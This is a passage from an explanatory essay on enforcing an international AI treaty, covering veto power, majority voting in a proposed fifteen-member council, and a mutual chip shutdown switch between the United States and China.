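The countries most able to build a dangerous model would lose little from any of these suspensions, because they have their own chips, engineers and AI companies. The United States is home to Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, and Scher and colleagues note that China has an emerging supply chain of its own. Neither country needs foreign help to keep a register. Either could also veto a finding against itself, just as it could veto an inspection.

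Changing the voting rule would help only a little. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* proposes a fifteen-member council that decides by majority, so the United States or China could lose a vote. But the other members would still have few AI benefits to withhold from the country that lost. They would have to withhold something outside the treaty, such as access to their markets, and smaller countries might suffer more from a trade dispute than the country they were trying to punish.

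The two leading countries could also give each other something to lose. Scher and colleagues mention a switch built into each country's large groups of chips that would let the other country shut them off permanently. The switch would work quickly and without a vote. But a false alarm could destroy chips worth billions of dollars, and the owner might be able to disable the switch. Scher and colleagues think chip security that can resist a determined government probably needs another two to five years of research.
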